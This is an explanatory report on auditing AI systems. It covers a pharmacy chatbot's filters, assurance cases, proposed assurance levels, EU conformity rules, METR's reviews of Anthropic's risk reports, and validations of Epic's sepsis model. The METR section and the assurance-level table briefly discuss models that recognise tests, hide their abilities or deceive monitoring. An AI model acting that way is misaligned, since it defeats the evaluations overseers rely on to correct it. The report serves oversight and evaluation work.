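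A stricter pass mark requires a larger test. If 1% of harmful messages get past both filters, the chance that a random sample of 300 harmful messages contains no misses is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds no misses in such a sample can therefore be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 messages without a miss.

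A good model card saves auditors the most work when they test the parts of a system. If a filter's card gives its error rates, threshold and test data, the auditor can repeat a few of the tests to check the figures and concentrate on what the developer left out. For example, if the developer tested the filter only on long English forum posts, the auditor would try short messages, spelling mistakes and the other languages that customers use. If the card has no test results, the auditor has to do all the testing.

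Auditors next check whether each part passes on the right information, in the right form and at the right time. For example, the search software might find the right leaflet but send the language model only the first 300 words, leaving out a later warning about children. The model could then summarise that text accurately and still give a parent an answer without the warning. An auditor could find the fault by comparing the full leaflet, the text that reached the model and the answer.

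Davis and colleagues list four common integration faults from a case study of aircraft systems. Each could also occur in the chatbot:

| Fault | Possible example in the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Parts act in the wrong order | The chatbot replies before the second filter has finished |
| A change reduces the safety margin | An engineer removes one filter to make the chatbot faster |
| The right people don't get a warning | A filter stops working and nobody receives an alert |
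| An unfamiliar input produces an unexpected output | A customer sends a photograph of a prescription and the chatbot guesses the medicine |

An auditor can cause some of these faults deliberately in a copy of the system. They could switch off a filter, for instance, to see whether the chatbot stops answering or keeps answering with less protection. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that auditors reproduce a suspected failure to check its cause, and that they list any interactions they couldn't test.

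### Testing staff and fallback procedures

Even if the software passes every test, the service can fail because of how people use it. Suppose the chatbot receives 600 messages an hour and refers 3% of them, or 18, to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist on duty can answer only 12 an hour, the queue will grow by six an hour, and 48 customers will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. The auditor needs staff rotas and live records as well as the chatbot's referral rate to discover this.

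The auditor should also observe how the pharmacists handle the conversations referred to them. They may have the authority to correct the chatbot but approve its answers without reading them when they are busy. One commenter on the robustness requirements warned against this "rubber-stamping". Davis and colleagues cite an audit of a child-protection algorithm that examined how social workers changed or kept their own risk scores in response to the algorithm's. In a similar test at the pharmacy, the auditor could include some wrong answers among the referred conversations and count how many the pharmacists correct. The test should use invented customers so that nobody receives dangerous advice.

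Fallback procedures matter most when an outside supplier fails. Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. According to Davis and colleagues, its only means of appeal was a Google Form. Information about the model's accuracy would not have helped Belo prepare. The pharmacy's auditor could block the connection to the language model during a planned trial and measure how long staff take to move customers to a phone line.

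### Recording the findings and repeating the tests

The auditor's report should let another person understand how each test led to its conclusion. For the joint filter test, the report should record the versions and thresholds of both filters, where the messages came from, how many got through and which languages the test left out. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend tracking each unresolved problem and testing it again after an attempted fix. For example, if the pharmacy adds a third filter, the auditor should check that it catches the messages the other two missed.

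An audit's conclusions can go out of date, just as a model card can. The pharmacy might change a filter, add medicines or put fewer pharmacists on duty. A supplier might also update the language model without the pharmacy doing anything, so the contract should require notice of updates.

One respondent in the robustness study cautioned against reassessing a system after every minor change, and the researchers recommend retesting in proportion to the risk. If the pharmacy replaces filter B, for example, the auditor should repeat the joint test, and should also recalculate the pharmacists' workload if the new filter refers more conversations to them. The auditor usually wouldn't need to test the leaflet search again.

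### How AI audits compare with aviation audits

Davis and colleagues reviewed the research on audits that look beyond the model. They screened 4,259 documents, most of them from a search of six databases in November 2024, and kept 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system, or several systems, fit together. These audits looked at three kinds of integration, which the researchers illustrate with medical examples:

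- **Between the parts of one system:** does sending patients' records to a diagnostic model introduce formatting errors that change its output?
- **Between a system and its surroundings:** how do doctors use a system's recommendations when deciding which patients to see first?
- **Between several AI systems:** how do a commercial language model's summaries of patient records affect another system that predicts risk?

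The review found the least evidence on connections between several AI systems. Auditors usually examined the general-purpose model and the product built on it separately, and the developers of the two rarely worked together on an audit. This leaves a gap where a company such as the pharmacy depends on somebody else's model.

Davis and her co-authors then compared the audits with three conditions that the aviation industry applies:

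| Condition in aviation | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Independent, outside auditors | Most audits had none, and nearly 75% used an internal approach |
| A systematic process that follows a standard or certification scheme | Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established one |
| Tests at the same level as the fault, so that system faults get system tests | The researchers consider this condition met, because they selected documents that looked beyond the model |

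They are probably too generous on the third condition. They also report that many documents treated a model's performance as if it were the whole system's. One audit of software that classifies skin cancers, for example, claimed to examine systems but used only model measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases detected. While 69% of the documents assessed technical performance, only 10.3% covered compatibility between parts, and 6.9% covered whether people had clear authority to oversee the system.

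Independent audits are difficult because the people with the best access usually work for the company. An outside auditor may have to rely on the company for data, logs and contact with suppliers, while an internal auditor may hesitate to criticise a colleague's work. The Pymetrics auditors were outsiders who cooperated with the company to get access. That is a reasonable compromise if the auditors disclose who paid them and what they couldn't examine.

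The review found that 38 of the 58 documents (65.5%) only proposed or conceptualised a method. Most of this research therefore doesn't show whether the methods find faults in practice, how much they cost or whether two auditors would reach the same conclusion. The review relied mainly on academic databases, so it probably missed some audits by companies and community groups, and its search is two years old. A company that asks for a "system audit" should still find out what the auditor will test, since the 58 documents contained more than 28 different approaches.

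### Cost, repeatability and local results

Critics can fairly object that testing a whole system is expensive and hard to repeat, and that the results apply to only one site. A test of one pharmacy's staff, for example, is of little use to anyone else.

The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of parts. A system with ten parts has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, before counting larger combinations. Auditors can start with parts that exchange information and parts that back each other up, instead of testing every combination. If the bill of materials lists 11 connections and the only backup is the second filter, the auditor has 12 tests to consider. The joint filter test takes little extra work because the auditor can use the same messages to test each filter separately.

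Trials with staff cost more, and a small pharmacy may not be able to afford them. Owotogbe and colleagues accept that limited resources may force an auditor to run fewer tests, but they want the conclusion to cover only what the auditor tested. One respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". A shop that uses AI to recommend shampoo could reasonably only read the model's card and try the system for an afternoon.

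Audits of a whole AI system are hard to repeat, partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question. An auditor can reduce this problem by saving the test messages, keeping the versions and settings fixed, and running each message several times. The auditor can't recreate a busy Saturday at the pharmacy, but could observe several Saturdays and report the range of waiting times. That range would be less precise than a benchmark score but more useful for deciding how many pharmacists to employ.

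The objection that results are local is strongest for the staff and fallback tests. The chain's branches could share software test results if they all use the same versions and settings. But the same chatbot could be safe at a city branch with a pharmacist on duty all night and unsafe at a village branch whose pharmacist leaves at six, because the village branch may not handle referrals well. The auditor would therefore need to visit a sample of different branches.

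Companies could divide the work to keep the cost down. The model's developer would test the model, the firm that built the chatbot would test the connections once for all its customers, and each pharmacy would test its own staff and fallback procedures. The developer and the chatbot firm would each need to pass on enough detail about versions, settings and test conditions for the next company to tell whether the earlier results still applied.

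## Assurance cases, levels of assurance and certification

An assurance case is a written argument that states a claim about a system, explains why the claim should hold, and gives evidence for each step. For example, an inspection of a pharmacy's chatbot might produce 40 separate results, and an assurance case would connect them to the single judgement a manager needs to decide whether to launch it.

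Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its claim is about safety. The method comes from industries in which one failure can kill many people. In 1988 explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. A public inquiry recommended that the operators of British offshore platforms explain in writing why each one was safe, and since 1992 regulations have required them to submit these cases to a regulator. An operator has to argue that its own platform is safe, not just show that it followed a list of rules, and the regulator can reject the argument.

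A bad safety case can be worse than none because people rely on it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had looked for support for that assumption.

### A small assurance case for a chatbot

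Suppose the pharmacy will accept its chatbot if fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions results in a dangerously wrong answer reaching a customer. It has added a program that compares each draft answer with the medicine's leaflet and sends doubtful drafts to a pharmacist. Its case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions leads to a dangerously wrong answer | The three claims below |
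| Claim 1 | The language model's draft is dangerously wrong for at most 1% of questions | **The model card**, which reports 0.9% on 10,000 test questions |
| Claim 2 | The checking program stops at least 92% of dangerously wrong drafts | The pharmacy's own test with 2,000 wrong drafts |
| Claim 3 | A pharmacist corrects every wrong draft that the program stops | Trial shifts and logs |
| Assumption | Customers ask questions like those in the developer's test | None |

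The argument is that if 1% of drafts are dangerously wrong and 8% of those get past the checking program, then 1% × 8% = 0.08% of questions lead to a dangerous answer, or 0.8 in 1,000. The model card supports one of the three claims, and the pharmacy has to find evidence for the other two itself.

The assumption is the weak point. Doctors may have written the developer's test questions in full sentences, while a customer might type "can i have the pink ones w my heart pills". If the model is dangerously wrong on 2% of real questions, the result is 2% × 8% = 0.16%, or 1.6 in 1,000. The top claim is then false, even though the model card is accurate and the pharmacy ran its tests properly.

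If the pharmacy's experts think there is a 30% chance that real questions are this much harder, the argument can't justify more than 70% confidence in the top claim. More tests confirming that the checking program stops 92% of wrong drafts wouldn't raise that limit. The pharmacy would do better to take a few thousand real questions from its phone and email records and have pharmacists grade the model's answers. Writing the case down helps because readers can see that the table lists no evidence for the assumption.

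### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long distinguished between two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For limited assurance, they mainly question managers and look for figures that don't fit, then report that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, they collect much more evidence, for instance by confirming balances with the bank and counting stock, and give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair.

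The wording of an auditor's conclusion matters for AI too. An auditor could truthfully say "We found no evidence of dangerous answers" after testing a chatbot for one afternoon. Saying "In our opinion, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers is dangerously wrong" requires far more work, and the auditor can turn out to be mistaken.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, extend this idea to the companies that develop the most capable models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

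| Level | Time | Main access | What a reader can conclude | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a software connection, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents and key staff | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system | Staff who don't follow written policy; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
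| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; records of incidents and decisions; interviews across the company | The auditors saw most of the evidence directly, and practice matched policy in the areas they sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely to be true | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
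| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The two highest levels weren't feasible when they wrote, but they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

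A recent evaluation illustrates a low level of assurance. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers learned more than they would have from Anthropic alone, but a mistake in Anthropic's figures could easily have led to a mistake in METR's conclusions.

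At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead. A developer might have excellent safeguards on its public chatbot while its own engineers use a version with fewer restrictions. Even if the chatbot is secure, the servers that store the model might not be, and a thief could then copy the model and run it without safeguards.

The levels are a proposal, and some of the people who wrote it work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit if more companies commissioned audits. The levels would still help a buyer, who could ask which level an auditor worked to instead of accepting the word "audited".

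### Model, system and governance reviews

Companies can also examine themselves. Large firms commonly have internal auditors, who report directly to the board so that the managers they criticise can't suppress the findings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest dividing this work at AI developers into three kinds of review:

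| Review | What auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether filters and refusals work | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and how concerns reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

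These ratings are the researchers' judgements, but their reasons are sensible. A new jailbreak can make last month's test of a model's refusals obsolete, whereas a company rarely changes who has the authority to stop a release. Model reviews also need scarce specialists, while many existing IT auditors could check access controls.

Choosing only the cheapest review would be a mistake. Governance auditors might confirm that a safety committee approved every release without discovering that the test results the committee saw were wrong. Model auditors might find that a model refuses dangerous requests but not check whether someone could steal it. Gomez and colleagues therefore see advantages in combining all three reviews, despite the higher total cost.

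A yearly schedule would be too slow for the model reviews. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so an annual review would examine roughly one in three. The board could review governance at fixed intervals and tie model reviews to releases.

### A framework for third-party assurance

The proposals above are for a few very large developers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process that outside assessors could use at many kinds of organisation. They mention model cards among the existing tools for responsible AI, and argue that such tools often focus on technical staff or are hard to apply to real systems.

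They set five requirements. The process should examine both how people built a system and what the system produces. It should cover every stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it after launch, and everyone involved, including users and the people the system affects. It should also give assessors clear instructions, lead to specific recommendations, and have evidence that it works.

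Their prototype has four parts:

- **Responsibility matrix:** who should do what at each stage, and who only needs to be consulted or informed.
- **Interview protocol:** questions for each group, to find out whether people carried out those responsibilities.
- **Maturity matrix:** a rubric of good practice at each stage, against which the assessor rates the process and its results.
- **Report template:** a standard layout for findings and recommendations, based on reports in accounting.

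For a tool that ranks applicants for housing assistance, a model card could report how accurately the tool predicts which applicants will become homeless. An assessor following the protocol would also ask the agency's leaders why they chose that as the goal, ask caseworkers when they override the ranking, and ask applicants whether they understood the decision. The assessor might learn that the model is accurate but was built for the wrong goal.

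Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a housing tool of this kind at a public agency and on software that tags business documents at a large private company. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, can be used in different organisations and can find problems specific to each system. The tests also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

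This is modest evidence. The research team applied its own framework, so the pilots can't show whether someone outside the team could use it equally well or whether two assessors would reach the same conclusion. The six experts judged whether the framework seemed useful, which is easier to establish than whether it finds more faults than a good auditor would without it. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that a better process causes better results. They assess both process and results because each gives incomplete information about a system's quality.

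They call this work "assurance" to distinguish it from an audit, which they describe as more retrospective and punitive. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for examinations that also cover a company's processes, so the two terms overlap.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

Certification reduces an assessment to a yes or a no. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. In many cases the provider carries out this assessment itself. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties, which now apply from the dates in this table:

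| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance | The provider may do so if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise an outside "notified body" must | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | The notified body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |

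A company that sells software for sorting job applications can therefore assess its own product. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the law, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Authorities can demand the documents later, but no outsider has to read them before the product is sold.

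The technical documentation overlaps with a good model card. It must cover the system's purpose, its limitations, and its accuracy for the specific groups of people the provider intends it to be used on. It must also cover human oversight and how the parts of the system fit together, which a model card doesn't.

If a notified body is involved, it examines the documents and the quality management system, and can ask for further tests. Its certificate for a listed use lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. An ordinary customer-service chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, so the pharmacy wouldn't need to do any of this, although a chatbot that recommended treatments might count as a medical device.

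### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, gives people clear responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and corrects problems it finds. An outside certification body can check that the organisation follows the standard and issue a certificate, usually for three years with yearly visits.

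The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate. A company could find that its chatbot gives 5% of customers the wrong refund policy, record who accepted that risk, schedule another review and meet the standard without reducing the error rate. A certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for such problems, but it can't replace Claim 2 in the pharmacy's assurance case. Buyers also need to check the certificate's scope, because it may cover only part of the company.

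### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to an assurance case. One section covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and argues through eight numbered claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.

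The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four sub-claims, but from each one it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion, but as with the pharmacy's two filters, that depends on whether they share a weakness.

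Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognised a test could behave well in the alignment assessment and also hide its abilities, which would weaken both the first claim and the third.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reason matters for the next model, because limited ability stops being a protection as models improve.

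They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Asking whether a company's tests could have found a problem is perhaps the most useful thing an outside reader can contribute. The company is less likely to ask, because it naturally treats finding no problem as good news.

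Jurkovic and colleagues had read an internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version might have judged the monitoring more favourably, with no way to know they were doing so.

But the internal report was the reviewers' only source, so they could test its reasoning but not its facts. If Anthropic had miscounted the incidents its monitoring caught, the reviewers would probably have repeated the error. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after comments and kept its conclusions.

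Outside reviews have also led to changes in the documents themselves. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found that an earlier risk report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. At the same time, it published an updated review to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had worked from drafts with and without redactions.

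### Deeper access and less public evidence

METR had much better access for its next reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed three weeks later. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other data for this review. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

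A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the disadvantage. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up their work. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But it reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

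The November team knew more than the October reviewers, who could publish everything they wrote, but its readers had to take more on trust.

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She has worked on METR's investigations but was giving her own views. She thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and she would rather have evaluators produce new evidence than check a safety case line by line. If they publish that evidence, other companies can copy methods that work, outside scientists can draw their own conclusions, and everyone can judge how well the evaluators did.

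Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidential access, since some details could help attackers or competitors and need an expert to interpret. They suggest that auditors view the most sensitive material on company premises or on monitored computers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to assume the worst and report accordingly. That would at least penalize the company for secrecy, though readers still wouldn't know what the missing evidence was. Cotra's approach is better suited to questions that experts still disagree about, such as how to detect misalignment. For a factual question, such as whether a safety committee approved a release, a trustworthy auditor's word may be enough.

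### Auditors who depend on the company

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may worry about losing a client. METR doesn't accept cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but its independence is still disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile newsletter post, points out that METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. It also traces part of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them.

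METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, which an organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have done. Still, readers can't tell whether a more independent auditor would have been harsher.

Gyges makes a stronger argument about size and authority. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR can examine only a small part of what the company does. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so after such a public announcement would attract attention, however.

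Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient firm. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company would pay for the audit. The proposal also calls for a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. These are mostly still proposals, so for now a reader has to look for the disclosure of financial ties at the top of each assessment.

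### Old conclusions and substitute systems

METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It appeared 113 days later, after Anthropic had released a newer generation. The review could still show whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, but a customer couldn't assume that its conclusion applied to the model on sale.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors list the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and automatically withdraw the finding when any of those conditions changes. In the pharmacy's case, Claim 1 would lapse as soon as the supplier replaced the language model, while the trial shifts supporting Claim 3 might remain useful evidence for another year.

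The company might also show auditors a different system from the one it sells. Volkswagen did this with about 11 million diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer could do it by accident, for example if an engineer relaxed a filter for some customers after the auditors had tested the stricter setting.

At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures to check whether the test copy matches the public system. They might send 1,000 fixed questions to the test copy twice, to learn how much its answers normally vary, and then send the same questions through the public website. If the website's answers differed from the test copy's by much more than that normal variation, it would suggest that the two aren't the same. The cryptographic attestation described earlier offers stronger proof that the model's file hasn't changed,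 but it doesn't show that the filters, instructions and search software around the model are the same. The auditor needs to compare those settings directly and keep checking them after the audit.

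## Model documentation and system assessment compared on a hospital sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Prompt treatment improves the chances of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, the health-record vendor, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, and researchers have since tested it many times. Their results help separate the problems hospitals could have learned about from a good model card from those they could have found only by testing the alerts or watching them in use.

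### What Epic documented and what Michigan found

Epic told its customers that its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC here is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, and guessing would get 0.5. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation, using about 38,500 stays at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

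Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6. The results at that threshold were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those (843 of 6,971) involved sepsis. Of the stays it didn't flag, 95% didn't involve sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% among all stays.

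If staff had checked each flagged patient only once, they would have had to check about eight to find one with sepsis. If they had rechecked patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, only 183 hadn't received antibiotics in time. The alert was meant to prevent such delays, but these patients made up about one in 38 of everyone it flagged, including those without sepsis.

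University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, who blamed the gap between Epic's figures and the researchers' on two choices Epic made during development. Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills, which different hospitals fill in differently. It also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was sound on its own definition of sepsis, but that the definition wasn't one that mattered to patients.

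In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021), a commentary published with the study, Habib, Lin and Grant argued that hospitals need their own data scientists to check such models, much as they already have clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. They also thought that developers of more complex models would have to publish more, because hospitals might be unable to validate those models themselves.

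### Epic's response and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said a threshold of 6 was rather low, and that it might suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would do better with a higher one.

Epic's argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have caused the model to miss more sepsis cases, and it was already missing 67% of them. The threshold of six was within the range of five to eight that Epic suggested. Nor can the choice of threshold explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic's argument about tuning is stronger, since later versions that hospitals adjusted to their own patients did much better.

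Epic also denied that the model was secret. Hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and customers could read about its training and accuracy on a private website. So a hospital that already used Epic's software could have investigated the model, but an outside researcher or a patient had much less information.

Epic had started work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company changed its definition of sepsis to the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can also train version 2 on their own records.

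Researchers published three validations of version 2 in 2026. Each reported results at a threshold that caught about 60% of sepsis cases, so the shares of correct alerts are roughly comparable:

| Study | Where | Model used | AUC per stay | Flagged stays that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 9 hospitals in four health systems | Tuned to each site | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
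| Dutta and colleagues | 9 hospitals in Massachusetts General's network | Trained on the network's records | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 3 hospitals near Boston | Epic's general version | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The largest of these, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 hospital visits. Version 1 was still running in the background at all four health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Version 2 did better at every site and roughly doubled the share of correct alerts. Singh and another member of the 2021 team took part in the study, so some of the model's best-known critics have confirmed that it improved.

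Epic's documentation for version 2 was also consistent with later results. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) reported an AUC of 0.89, with 20% of alerts correct. These figures were at least as good as those Epic had reported from its own three test sites, where the AUC was 0.84 to 0.88 and 14% to 20% of alerts were correct. The AUC rose to 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for hospital quality reporting, and fell to 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A card that gives an AUC for "sepsis" without defining it is therefore hard to interpret.

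*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65. Epic told Vaidya that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of version 2, but the older results still matter to the more than 100 healthcare organisations that were using version 1 in August 2025. At that time, 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

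### The same model in different hospitals

Even the improved model performs differently from one hospital to the next. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Atlanta. Epic recommends starting tests of version 2 at 25. If both had used 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and Emory would have had more false alarms than at 37.

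The workload also varies by hospital. A threshold that caught 60% of cases would flag about 190 patients per 1,000 visits at Michigan but about 50 at MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland. Michigan has more patients with sepsis, and the model is worse at telling them apart from the others, perhaps because so many patients there have complicated illnesses. Version 1 also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to a study of nine hospitals summarised in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

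A developer could put results like these on a model card, and a hospital could look for the test site most like itself. But the hospital would still have to choose a threshold using data from its own patients.

### Whether an alert arrives in time

An alert is useful only if it tells staff something they don't already know. To test this, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, took 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine and measured version 1 three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time:

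| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged stays that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so an alert at that point gave a doctor almost no information. The model had probably been relying on signs that doctors were already worried, such as an order for antibiotics, which was one of its inputs. Some of the drop may instead be because earlier scores are based on less information about the patient.

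In about 85% of the sepsis cases, staff acted before the patient met the formal criteria, so the last row is closest to what a hospital wants to know. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 at two emergency departments in Texas and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

Version 2 is much better in this respect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians appeared to recognise sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and the typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did so, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues had more mixed results. Excluding scores after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but excluding those after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use to check for sepsis, reduced the AUC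 to 0.75.

Hospitals also have to decide how often to repeat an alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each high score, instead of counting each stay once. It did for only about 4% of high scores, so staff would have seen 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

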